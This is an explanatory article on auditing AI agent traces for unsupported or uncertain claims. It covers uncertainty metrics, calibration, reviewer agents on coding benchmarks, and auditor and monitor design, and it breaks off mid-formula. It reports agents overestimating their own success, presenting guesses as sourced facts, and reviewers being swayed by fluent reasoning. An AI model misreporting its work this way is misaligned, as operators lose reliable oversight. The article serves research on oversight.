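# Auditing the finished runs of AI agents for uncertainty and weak evidence

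## What it means to audit a finished agent run

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a calculator. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final answer, and the trace is the record of that run. Auditing a finished run means reviewing its trace. The auditor is a separate process, usually another language model, that looks for claims (single checkable statements in the answer) that the agent made while unsure or without good support. It reports each problem as a finding to the operator, the person or team responsible for the agent.

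Operators need audits because an agent typically writes up a guess in the same prose as a fact it looked up, so the answer alone does little to distinguish them. Agents also tend to overestimate their own success when asked. To tell a guess from a fact, an auditor has to check the trace or question the model again.

### One run, step by step

In an invented run, an analyst asks an agent for the size of the European home heat pump market in 2025, in euros, with a source. The agent searches once, opens one old page, fills the gap with a guess and returns a figure without a caveat. The run's trace has six entries.

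| Entry | Content | What an auditor could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Instruction | Give the 2025 market size in euros, with a source | The figure must be for 2025 |
| 2. Tool call | Search for "European home heat pump market size" | The query has no year in it |
| 3. Tool output | A trade page from 2022 with a figure of €8.0 billion for 2021 | One source, four years too old |
| 4. Written reasoning | No 2025 figure here; growth was probably about 12% a year | No tool output contains the 12% |
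| 5. Tool call and output | Calculator: 8.0 × 1.12⁴ = 12.59 | Correct arithmetic on a guessed input |
| 6. Answer | The market was worth €12.6 billion in 2025, with a link to the trade page | The link does not support the figure, and "probably" has gone |

Someone who reads only the last entry sees a precise number and a link. The missing year in the search is a weak hint of a problem, since the search could still have returned a good page. The age of the page is a stronger hint. The fourth entry is conclusive, because the growth rate first appears there without a source.

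The calculator step does a good deal of damage by hiding how unsure the agent was about its input, though it looks harmless. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, describe how a shaky intermediate decision passes to the next step as a well-formed query, passage or number, which that step treats as a firm premise. They explain that a tool call has room for the chosen value but not for the alternatives. If the agent is nearly tied between 5%, 12% and 20% growth and picks 12%, the calculator gets the same input as if the agent firmly believed 12%, and returns 12.59, to two decimal places.

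An auditor can follow this only if the record is full enough. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that registers a database call but omits the query and the returned data, so nobody can reconstruct the action. The paper also calls for recording retries, fallbacks and human approvals, which current traces often lack. When a necessary field is missing, its framework returns "undecidable" instead of a pass or a violation. The framework is meant for rules of conduct, but the same verdict suits factual claims. For example, without the text of the trade page, an auditor cannot tell whether it held a 2025 figure.

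The written reasoning matters for a similar reason. Without it, the heat-pump trace would contain only a search, a page and a calculation with an unexplained 1.12 in it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study of how well monitors detect misbehaviour in reasoning models, found that monitors with access to the written reasoning outperformed those that saw only actions. But *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that a model can write a plausible justification that does not reflect the computation behind its answer. An auditor can therefore treat an admission of doubt as a good reason to investigate, but should not be much reassured if there is none.

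### Uncertainty and thin evidence

The heat-pump answer can have two problems. The model may be uncertain, meaning that it would answer differently if asked again or that it assigns a low probability to its answer being right. The evidence in the trace may also be thin, meaning that the support for a claim is missing, irrelevant, contradictory or too slight. An auditor can find thin evidence just by reading the trace, but it usually needs the model's probabilities, the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right, or more samples to find uncertainty.

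Four variants of the run show how the two combine:

- **Sure, with good evidence.** The agent finds an official release with the 2025 total and returns that total on every repetition.
- **Unsure, with good evidence.** The release has one column for equipment and another for equipment plus installation. The agent quotes the equipment figure correctly in one run and the larger figure in the next, because the question allows both readings.
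- **Unsure, on thin evidence.** The agent finds only the 2021 figure and assumes growth of 5% in one run, 12% in another and 20% in a third.
- **Sure, on thin evidence.** The agent finds only the 2021 figure and assumes 12% every time, perhaps because that rate was common in its training text.

Confident answers based on weak evidence are the hardest to catch. Asking the model the same question again returns €12.6 billion, and asking for its confidence may well return 90%. Neither check reveals the weak evidence, so someone has to compare the claim with the trace.

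Thin evidence is also different from error. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, tested this with small tables in which one field that could change the answer was marked "not supplied". The instructions explained that this meant unknown, not false, and allowed one tool call to fetch the value. In one experiment, the model Qwen3-32B gave a firm answer without fetching the value in 21 of the 64 cases that required it. Ten of those answers were wrong. The other eleven were right by luck, and an auditor working from an answer key would have passed them.

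Bronder's test checks for support without an answer key. A program fills the empty field with each permitted value in turn. If different values lead to different correct answers, a firm answer given without the value is unsupported. A web search has no such clearly defined field, but an auditor can apply a rough version of the test to the heat-pump run. With growth of 5% a year, the answer would have been €9.7 billion, so the claim depends on a growth rate that the agent never looked up.

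In a larger experiment, 33 of 512 first responses from the same model ended in an unsupported firm answer. They came from 31 prompts, each of which Bronder had run twice. Both attempts failed on two of the prompts, but on the other 29 only one did. Thin evidence was therefore mostly accompanied by unstable behaviour in this experiment, and a second sample would have given some warning. A second model, Gemma 4, fetched the value in all 512 of its responses. The tasks are artificial and the setups few, so the rates are a poor guide to deployed agents, but the distinction between an unsupported answer and a wrong one does not depend on the rates.

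*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that, in real web searches, claims with no support in the pages an agent cited or retrieved tended to be less factual than claims with support.

### Measuring uncertainty in a single answer

Researchers designed most methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty to apply to a single question and answer. Four of these methods recur in work on agents.

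The first method uses token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability given the text so far. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is their product, 0.36. Multiplying more probabilities gives long answers low values, so researchers often average the logarithms instead, which here corresponds to 0.71 per token. The method needs almost no extra computation, but many leading models do not provide the probabilities. It also confuses doubt about the facts with doubt about the phrasing, because a model may split probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which mean the same thing.

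A simpler method, stated confidence, is to ask the model how likely it is to be right. This works with any model that returns text. Lin and colleagues describe these estimates as systematically overconfident, with high, rounded numbers, and cite evidence that the estimates can shift towards what the questioner seems to prefer. A related method, P(True), shows the model its own proposed answer and takes the probability it assigns to the word "True".

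Repeated sampling estimates a model's confidence without relying on its self-assessment. The auditor asks the model the same question ten times and takes the share of the most common answer as the confidence, which uses ten times the compute. Differences in wording are a problem here too, because ten sentences with the same meaning can be counted as ten different answers.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with the wording by grouping the sampled answers by meaning before measuring their spread. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, a judgement that a language model can make. In the version that needs no token probabilities, the share of samples in group *i* serves as its probability *pᵢ*, and

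semantic entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

Suppose we ask the heat-pump question ten times and get ten differently worded sentences. Six of them mean €12.6 billion, three mean €10 billion and one means €15 billion. The shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which add up to a semantic entropy of 0.90. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30. Treating every distinct sentence as a distinct answer would also give 2.30, hiding the agreement among the six.

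Grouping the answers takes judgement. In one of the paper's examples, the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups, and so signalled uncertainty where there was arguably none. The same problem arises with market figures, where someone has to decide whether "12.6" and "roughly 12 and a half" are the same answer.

A more serious limit is that the method is designed to detect only what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the University of Oxford's announcement (2024), Farquhar said that the method would not catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. For example, if an agent assumes 12% growth in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is zero.

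### How good is a confidence score?

Operators can judge the scores from any method by their calibration and discrimination. Scores are calibrated if confidence matches the success rate, so that about 80% of the runs rated 80% succeed. Discrimination is how well the scores separate successful runs from failed ones, and scores can have either property without the other.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and success rate across groups of runs, weighted by the number of runs in each group. Suppose a method rates 100 runs. It gives 60 of them a 90% chance of success, and 42 of those (70%) succeed. It gives the other 40 a 50% chance, and 18 of those (45%) succeed. The gaps are 20 and 5 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

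The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a random success scores above a random failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The 60 successes and 40 failures make 2,400 pairs. The success has the higher score in 42 × 22 = 924 pairs, and the scores are equal in 1,152. Counting half of the ties, the AUROC is (924 + 576) / 2,400, or 0.625.

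If every run instead gets a score of 60%, the base rate (the share of all runs that succeed), the ECE drops from 0.14 to zero. But every pair is now a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. An operator with time to check 20 runs would have to pick them at random and could expect to find 8 failures. With the original scores, the operator could check 20 of the runs rated 50% and expect to find about 11. Lin and colleagues state the general result that a constant score at the base rate is perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

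So an operator who must choose what to check should look at discrimination first. Calibration matters when somebody acts on the confidence score itself, for instance by accepting every answer above 95%. Readers should also compare published ECE values carefully, because the number and width of the groups can change which method scores better.

In its original tests, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of task and model, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning. Those tests used models such as LLaMA 2 on trivia, life-science and arithmetic questions, without tools.

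### Why a long run with tools needs more

When the agent writes "€12.6 billion", the model is more or less copying the 12.59 that the calculator has already returned. The token probabilities of the final figure will probably be high, however doubtful the growth rate was two entries earlier, so a score for the final answer alone is likely to miss that doubt.

Scoring every step and multiplying the scores does not fix this. Lin and colleagues show why with a coin toss. Suppose an agent takes two steps, and each succeeds only if the same toss lands heads. A score of 50% is perfectly calibrated for each step, and the product is 25%, but the whole run succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 25%, but the run never succeeds. The step scores leave out how the steps depend on each other, and an agent's steps usually are dependent, as when the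 vague search led to the old page, which led to the guess.

Some of the uncertainty also lies outside the model. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a run as a chain of the agent's actions, observations from tools and users, and states of the environment, which the agent sees only in part. The model's probabilities relate to its own actions and don't measure whether the trade page was accurate.

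Variation between runs is also harder to interpret. Oh and colleagues point out that a model may hesitate between two next steps because it has no good basis for choosing or because both are fine. Grouping by meaning helps less with actions than with sentences because, as Lin and colleagues note, two different database queries can return the same data, while two identical calls can return different data if something changed in between. Repeating a fifty-step run ten times also takes a lot of computation. Using the model's stated confidence instead takes less, but Oh and colleagues report that this confidence becomes more inflated as the agent's context fills up.

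In a pilot, they computed two token-based scores and stated confidence on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles service requests from a simulated user, and averaged each over the whole run. On retail tasks, AUROCs were between 0.575 and 0.597 for GPT-4.1 and between 0.468 and 0.523 for Kimi-K2.5, which is close to guessing. The best result on any task was 0.685, for GPT-4.1's stated confidence on telecom requests. Averaging is a crude way to combine steps, so a better method might score higher. But Lin and colleagues, who tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps, similarly found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only how far the run had progressed.

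### Reviewing after the run or monitoring during it

A monitor watches the agent while it works and can step in. In the heat-pump run, it could have reacted to the word "probably" in the fourth entry and required a second search. Bronder's automatic check, for example, held back each unsupported answer and requested the missing value. This raised the number of correct answers from 54 to all 64 without making any correct answer wrong, but it took 21 extra tool calls.

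A monitor has to judge an unfinished run. After the third entry the agent has found one old page, which is normal in the middle of a search, and it might open a newer page next. The complete trace shows that it never did. An auditor can compare every claim in the answer with every tool output without delaying the agent. How much a monitor slows the agent depends on what it does. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for software that checks and records actions before they take effect. A language model that rereads a long trace at every step would take far longer.

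An auditor who waits until a run has finished can no longer prevent anything the agent did during it. Nian and colleagues stress that any evidence nobody captured during the run is lost too. The delay matters more for some actions than for others. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong recipient. They argue that a monitor should weigh the expected result of stepping in against that of letting the agent continue, because two runs with the same risk of failure can differ greatly in how easily they recover. Once a run has finished, it is too late to make that choice. A finding the same evening still arrives in time if the €12.6 billion figure is only in the analyst's draft, but if the agent has already emailed it to clients, the operator can only send a correction.

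## Asking a second agent whether a coding run succeeded

Coding tasks are a convenient way to test auditors because automated checks show whether the agent succeeded. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of issues in real software repositories. The agent has to resolve each issue by writing a patch, a set of changes to the code. The changes average 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. A second agent, running on the same model as the first, then estimated how likely each attempt was to succeed.

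### Estimates before, during and after the run

The second agent could read files, search the code and look through its version history, but it could not run or change anything. It gave its estimates under four conditions:

- **Before the run**, it had only the issue and the repository.
- **During the run**, it also saw the steps taken so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through.
- **After the run**, it saw the issue, the finished patch and the repository with the patch applied.
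- **After the run, with a bug-finding prompt**, it had the same material, but the instructions told it to look for problems before giving a number.

The reviewer of the finished patch therefore never saw the trace, much as a colleague reviews a code change without having watched anyone write it.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 35% | 22% | 27% |
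| Mean estimate before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate after the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate with the bug-finding prompt | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the run | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the run | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC with the bug-finding prompt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| ECE after the run | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE with the bug-finding prompt | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

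All three models greatly overestimated the number of successes. In the ordinary review after the run, 72% of the failed patches received a success estimate of at least 70%, so an operator who accepted every patch with an estimate that high would have accepted most of the failures.

The estimates also separated good patches from bad ones poorly. For estimates made after the run, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC was 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude. Both intervals include 0.5, the value expected from guessing. Kaddour and colleagues stress that estimates made before the run, with less information, separated good patches from bad slightly better for all three models. But none of the differences is statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 100 tasks and only 22 to 35 successes per model. The safer conclusion is that seeing the finished patch did not noticeably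 help.

Combining the estimates made before and after the run can improve calibration without improving discrimination, or the reverse. Taking the lower of the two estimates reduced GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 but left its AUROC at 0.57. Taking the higher one worsened overconfidence but gave GPT its best AUROC, 0.68.

The reviewer's confidence fell during the runs. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, and GPT's dropped from 67% to 47%. These drops did little to distinguish failing runs, because the estimates fell by similar amounts for successful and failed runs. GPT's AUROC was 0.53 at both the first and last checkpoints. Claude's fell from 0.62 to 0.52, and its confidence fell slightly more on successful runs (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points). Only Gemini's estimates became more informative, with an AUROC that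 rose from 0.49 to 0.64. An operator who stopped runs whenever confidence dropped would therefore have stopped many that were going to succeed.

### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

An ordinary reviewer tends to look for reasons why a patch works. Under the bug-finding prompt, the reviewer must explore the code, search for edge cases and gaps, and report what it finds before estimating the chance of success.

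In one task, search results in the online book catalogue OpenLibrary were missing an identifier. The agent's patch added the identifier to the fields that the software requests from its search engine. The ordinary reviewer saw a small change that matched how the code treated similar identifiers, and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further and found that a different function, which assembles the response, would leave the field out even if the search engine returned it. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

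The first reviewer's evidence was true but too weak, because it showed that the software would request the field but not whether users would ever receive it. The bug-finding prompt does not always uncover such a problem. In the paper's opening example, the reviewer given that prompt noted only minor concerns and gave another failed patch an 85% chance of success.

The extra searching raised the average number of steps per task from 12.7 to 23.4 and the average cost from $0.23 to $0.52. The ECE fell for every model, and the share of failed patches rated 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. However, a reviewer could achieve much the same improvement by lowering its estimates for every patch.

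Suppose a reviewer gives every patch a 75% chance when 35% of them succeed. If a new prompt takes 12 points off each estimate, the ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.28, although the reviewer has learned nothing about any patch. To see whether this had happened, Kaddour and colleagues compared the drop in confidence on successful and failed runs:

| Model | Average drop on successful runs | Average drop on failed runs |
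|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

GPT became less confident whether or not something was wrong. For Gemini and Claude, the prompt lowered confidence more when something was wrong, so their AUROCs rose. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude), so the evidence that the prompt improves discrimination is suggestive at best.

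### Rescaling the scores instead

If the only problem is that the estimates are too high, an operator can correct them without paying for a longer review. Platt scaling is a common method. It takes runs whose outcomes are known and fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, so that the formula

rescaled probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

matches the observed successes as closely as possible, where *s* is the original estimate. As long as *a* is positive, a patch with a higher original estimate keeps a higher rescaled one. The order of the patches stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

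For GPT, rescaling the ordinary review brought the ECE down to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. The low ECE overstates how useful the rescaled estimates are. When the original estimates contain little information about the outcome, the best fit has an *a* close to zero, and every patch gets a probability near the base rate of 35%. Like a constant score, these probabilities would stop an operator from accepting a patch because of an unfounded 90% estimate, but would give hardly any guidance on which patches to check.

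The paper does not state whether the two numbers were fitted on the same 100 tasks used to measure the ECE. If they were, an ECE near zero is almost guaranteed, because the average output of this kind of fitted curve equals the observed success rate. If the fit used 50 tasks and the test used the other 50, the success rates of the two halves would typically differ by about 8 percentage points by chance alone, so an ECE of 0.01 would be unlikely. Cross-validation, which rotates the tasks used for fitting and testing, could also produce a low figure. In any of these cases, an operator should expect a larger error on new work, particularly if the tasks are harder or easier than those used for the fit.

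Work on other agent tasks supports the distinction. *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* applied Platt scaling to the stated confidence of agents on τ²-bench. This changed the AUROC by only about 0.3 standard errors, but changed a score that measures how accurate the probabilities are by about 43 standard errors. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that all three of its prompt-based methods overstated success, and recommended using their scores only for ranking unless they are recalibrated. The ranking still needs to be checked for each agent, because it was mostly not good enough in the SWE-bench Pro experiment.

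### Would newer models do better?

Nobody appears to have repeated the 100-task experiment with models from mid-2026 or later. Newer agents solve more coding tasks, so the overconfidence could look smaller even if the reviews were no better. If an agent succeeded on 70% of tasks and its reviewer still estimated 77%, the gap would be 7 points instead of Gemini's 55, even if the reviewer couldn't distinguish good patches from bad ones. A repetition would therefore need to report the AUROC as well.

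*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) provides some later evidence on the idea behind the bug-finding prompt. It had agents draft an answer and check its weakest claim before submitting it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, this cut the gap between stated confidence and accuracy by 11 to 21 percentage points across four models. Part of the reduction came from better answers, since the check happened early enough to fix mistakes. The method added less in autonomous coding. On 30 matched tasks, just saving work at checkpoints and reviewing the changes before submission accounted for five of its six net wins. On short command-line tasks, extra checks could do harm.

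### How independent is the reviewer?

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch anchors the reviewer, who starts judging how the code looks and stops thinking about how hard the task is. In their example, the task was to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the run, the second agent estimated a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was having to know, without a reference, the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the underlying browser software. After seeing the patch, it raised its estimate to 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.

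Anchoring would explain this, but so might the reviewer's inability to run the code, since a wrong name in otherwise sensible code could be hard to spot by reading alone. The experiment does not separate these explanations. It does suggest an easy precaution, asking the reviewer for the main risks before showing it the patch and then requiring it to address each one.

Another possible cause of the overconfidence is self-preference, the tendency of a model to rate its own work more highly. In a side experiment with 25 patches per pairing, GPT gave its own patches an average estimate of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. GPT had solved more of the full set of tasks, so its patches may have deserved some of the higher ratings they got from both reviewers. Estimates were too high in all four pairings, so the researchers ruled out self-preference as the main cause.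 An operator therefore can't prevent overconfidence just by using a reviewer from a different company. GPT's AUROC on Gemini's patches was only 0.39, although the sample is too small to conclude much from this.

A model can also judge its own patch less accurately in the conversation where it wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote patches for the earlier SWE-bench benchmark and rated their correctness from 0 to 10. When the model saw its patch in a new conversation, presented as material from a user, its ratings separated working from broken patches with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. The ratings rose mainly for incorrect patches. Allowing the model more reasoning did not consistently help.

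The 0.99 does not contradict the far lower values on SWE-bench Pro, because the models in this test wrote each patch in one step, with the relevant files already supplied. Only the comparison between conversations carries over. An auditor should start in a fresh session. The reviewers in the SWE-bench Pro experiment did, so this bias cannot explain their overconfidence. Khullar and colleagues also found much less bias, or none, when models rated work by other models or by people. An operator who tests a self-reviewing agent on a fixed set of patches written by others may therefore overestimate how well it will review its own.

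Simply telling a model that it wrote the patch had little effect in these tests. Studies of other material disagree about how much such labels matter. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models rate sets of story constraints chosen from a shared pool, so writing style could not reveal who had chosen them. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know the source, but the label "self" raised scores and "other" lowered them, whether or not the label was true. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge of written medical answers ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked it, and that hiding the names removed only about 8% of that bias.

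A likely reason for the difference is that judges respond to wording like their own, which appeared in the medical answers but not in the story constraints. Removing the author's name from a run before an audit is easy and may help a little, but it doesn't change the wording.

### Should the auditor see the agent's reasoning?

An agent's fluent explanation could mislead an auditor just as a plausible patch can, so some designs withhold the explanation. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits a long task into rounds. In each round, a manager sets a small piece of work with completion criteria, an executor does the work, and an auditor checks the result before the next round begins. The auditor receives the task, the criteria and the executor's short report, but not the executor's trace or reasoning. It may use the report to find the relevant files, windows or processes,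 but must base its conclusions on what it finds there.

The auditor has read-only access. If the software detects that the auditor has changed anything relevant, the auditor's report cannot be used to mark work as complete. In one task, an agent had to standardise a document's headings. The auditor read the document's underlying code and confirmed that all 15 headings had the required style. A glance at the page would have shown only that they looked right.

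With the model Qwen 3.7-Plus, the full system raised the share of tasks passed on WeaveBench, a benchmark of mixed desktop and command-line work, from 51.8% to 80.7%. On the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, the share rose from 69.7% to 77.2%. But these comparisons add the manager, the fresh contexts and the auditor together, so one cannot tell from them how much the auditor contributed or whether hiding the reasoning helped. Ma and colleagues also note that the system can still end up with a "confidently verified wrong answer" if it misunderstands what a task requires. The auditor used between 19% and 38% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark.

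*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct test of hiding the whole trace. It describes Sauron, an auditor that checks a finished run against a list of criteria, using both the trace of recorded actions and the final state of the files and data. Sauron's F1 score combines the share of flagged criteria that really failed with the share of failures it caught, and has a maximum of 1. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditing model, Sauron scored 0.96 on 860 criteria. Its score fell by 0.15 when the researchers removed the trace and left the final state.

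One of the paper's examples illustrates the loss. A user asks an agent to update a savings report, and one criterion is that the agent looked at a particular bank account before reporting the total. The finished report may contain a total even if the agent never looked at the account, and only the trace shows whether it did.

Even with the full trace, an auditor can still misjudge runs. In another test, Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in runs and compared each faulty version with a clean one. Gandalf, an existing auditor that normally inspects only the final state and the agent's answer, flagged 52% of the faulty versions and 43% of the clean ones. With the full trace, it flagged 74% of the faulty versions and 7% of the clean ones. But when the fault was a conflict between the agent's claims and the final state, it flagged the clean versions more often than the faulty ones, even with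 the trace. Sauron, which compares the trace with the state, flagged 97% of all faulty versions and 2% of the clean ones.

These results come from the team that built Sauron, and many of the faults were artificial. The auditors also had a list of what to check, whereas a reviewer of a SWE-bench Pro patch had to work out what a correct fix involves. The figures are therefore not evidence that newer models have solved the earlier problem, but they are a good reason to give an auditor the record of actions and tool outputs along with the resulting files.

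An operator can supply that record without the agent's written reasoning, which is the part most likely to persuade. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested the effect of the reasoning separately. They had models judge answers to factual and mathematical questions, first with the answer alone and then with the reasoning that led to it. On one set of factual questions, only 23.2% of the answers were right. The results for three of the judges, as shares of all answers, were:

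| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without reasoning | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without reasoning | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 65.8% | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.6% | 18.0% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.0% | 5.8% | 2.2% | 10.2% |

The reasoning persuaded the weak judge. The stronger judges found faults in it, but they also rejected more right answers. When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a more capable model than the one that wrote these answers, every judge, including the stronger ones, became more likely to accept wrong answers. Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, and nearly all judges became more likely to reject the answer. The judges were evidently reacting in part to how smoothly the argument read.

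Reconciling this with *Monitoring Monitorability*, where access to the reasoning helped monitors catch misbehaviour, is harder than it may seem. A monitor for misbehaviour looks for something incriminating, such as a stated intention to cheat, and a plain admission is good evidence, whereas a judge of correctness has to decide whether an argument holds, and a fluent argument can hide a false premise. An auditor could therefore check the claims against files and tool outputs first, then read the reasoning for doubts, such as a "probably", that the answer leaves out. Reading the reasoning last would also reduce the risk that the auditor adopts the agent's point of view. No published comparison seems to have tested this order on finished coding runs.

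*Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) describes a system that relies much more heavily on the trace. It extracts the evidence that the agent found in the repository and rebuilds the argument from the reported issue to the intended repair. Each step needs support from the issue, the evidence or an earlier step. The system then checks whether the patch carries out the repair. This could expose a patch that doesn't match what the agent had established. An intended repair that is itself wrong may be harder to catch if it follows from the files the agent chose to open.

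Operators can also show a judge the full trace only in suspicious cases. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 42 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in 9,218 runs. Where a task needed a model's judgement, the first judge received the final files and a summary of the trace. Simple rules then flagged doubtful scores, such as credit for an empty output or a run with no real activity, and a judge from a different model family reviewed them with the complete trace. This second judge found 143 positive scores that the evidence did not support, and the researchers set them to zero. That count covers only flagged cases, so a run with plausible files and a normal amount of activity could still have kept an unsupported score.

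## Estimating confidence from the recorded steps of a run

Reviewing a run with a second agent takes at least one more model call, and often many. An auditor can use less compute by taking the token probabilities that the agent's model produces anyway and estimating from them how likely the whole run was to succeed. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, fitted a small statistical model that makes this estimate. The flaws in simpler ways of combining steps help explain their method.

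### From reliable steps to a reliable run

We can write a run as a sequence *s₀, a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T*, where *s₀* is the starting situation, each *a* is an action by the agent (a tool call, a piece of reasoning or the answer), and each *o* is the observation that comes back. The confidence of step *t* is an estimate of the chance that action *a_t* is right, given everything before it. The reliability of the run is the probability that it achieves its goal.

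Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each step is right in 90% of runs, and a run succeeds only if all ten steps are right. A confidence of 90% at every step is then perfectly calibrated, but the reliability of the run could be almost anything up to 90%:

- If errors are independent, 0.9¹⁰ of the runs succeed, or about 35%.
- If all the errors fall in the same runs, 90% succeed.
- If no two errors ever fall in the same run, each step spoils a different tenth of the runs and none succeed.

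For two steps with success rates *p₁* and *p₂*, Lin and colleagues give the exact relationship:

chance that both are right = *p₁p₂* + *ρ*√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two outcomes. If both rates are 90%, the result is 0.81 + 0.09*ρ*. With more than two steps, even the correlations between pairs are not enough to determine the answer.

Multiplying does give the right result if each number is a conditional probability, the chance that a step is right given that all earlier steps were. If all errors fall in the same runs, these probabilities are 0.9 for the first step and 1 for the other nine, and their product is the correct 0.9. But estimating these probabilities takes many labelled runs, because fewer error-free runs remain at each later step.

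Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent has up to 50 steps to finish a chore. A planning program calculated how far the agent was from its goal, and a step counted as an error if it increased that distance. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of Qwen3.5-9B's runs would still be free of errors, but 62% were. Over all 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the real share was 27%.

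A product of stated confidences can be too low when errors cluster, but overconfidence can make it too high because small exaggerations in each confidence accumulate. In another of their experiments, a model answered chains of four separate questions. The ECE of its confidence in single answers was between 0.16 and 0.20, but multiplying the four confidences raised the ECE for the whole chain to between 0.36 and 0.53.

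### Rules for combining steps

The product is only one of several rules in use, and three invented runs help to compare them. In the first, the heat-pump run, the average token probability is 0.96 for the search query, 0.40 for the growth rate, 0.98 for the calculator call and 0.98 for the answer. The second has the same four steps plus ten routine ones at 0.99 each. In the third, the agent hesitates between two equally good search queries (0.40), then finds the official figure (0.96), converts it into euros (0.98) and answers (0.98).

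| Rule | Guessed growth rate | Same guess in a longer run | Harmless hesitation over the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Mean | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Least confident step | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Last step | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Weighted mean | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Averaging confidence across the steps obscures the bad guess, and more so as the run gets longer. Multiplying the steps' confidence gives a lower result with every extra step, even a routine one. Taking the lowest confidence avoids the effect of length but doesn't distinguish the bad guess from the harmless choice of query. The last step's confidence doesn't reflect the guess at all. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this. If every part of a task must succeed, the parts are independent, and the last part is not the least reliable, then the last part is at least as reliable as the whole run.

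Only the weighted mean separates the first run from the third. It gives a weight of 6 to the step that supplies the key figure, 2 to the answer and 1 to everything else, so a person or a fitted model has to decide in advance which steps matter.

### SAUP and UProp

SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation), which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns such weights from data. As Lin and colleagues describe it, SAUP calculates

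uncertainty of the run = Σ *w_t u_t*

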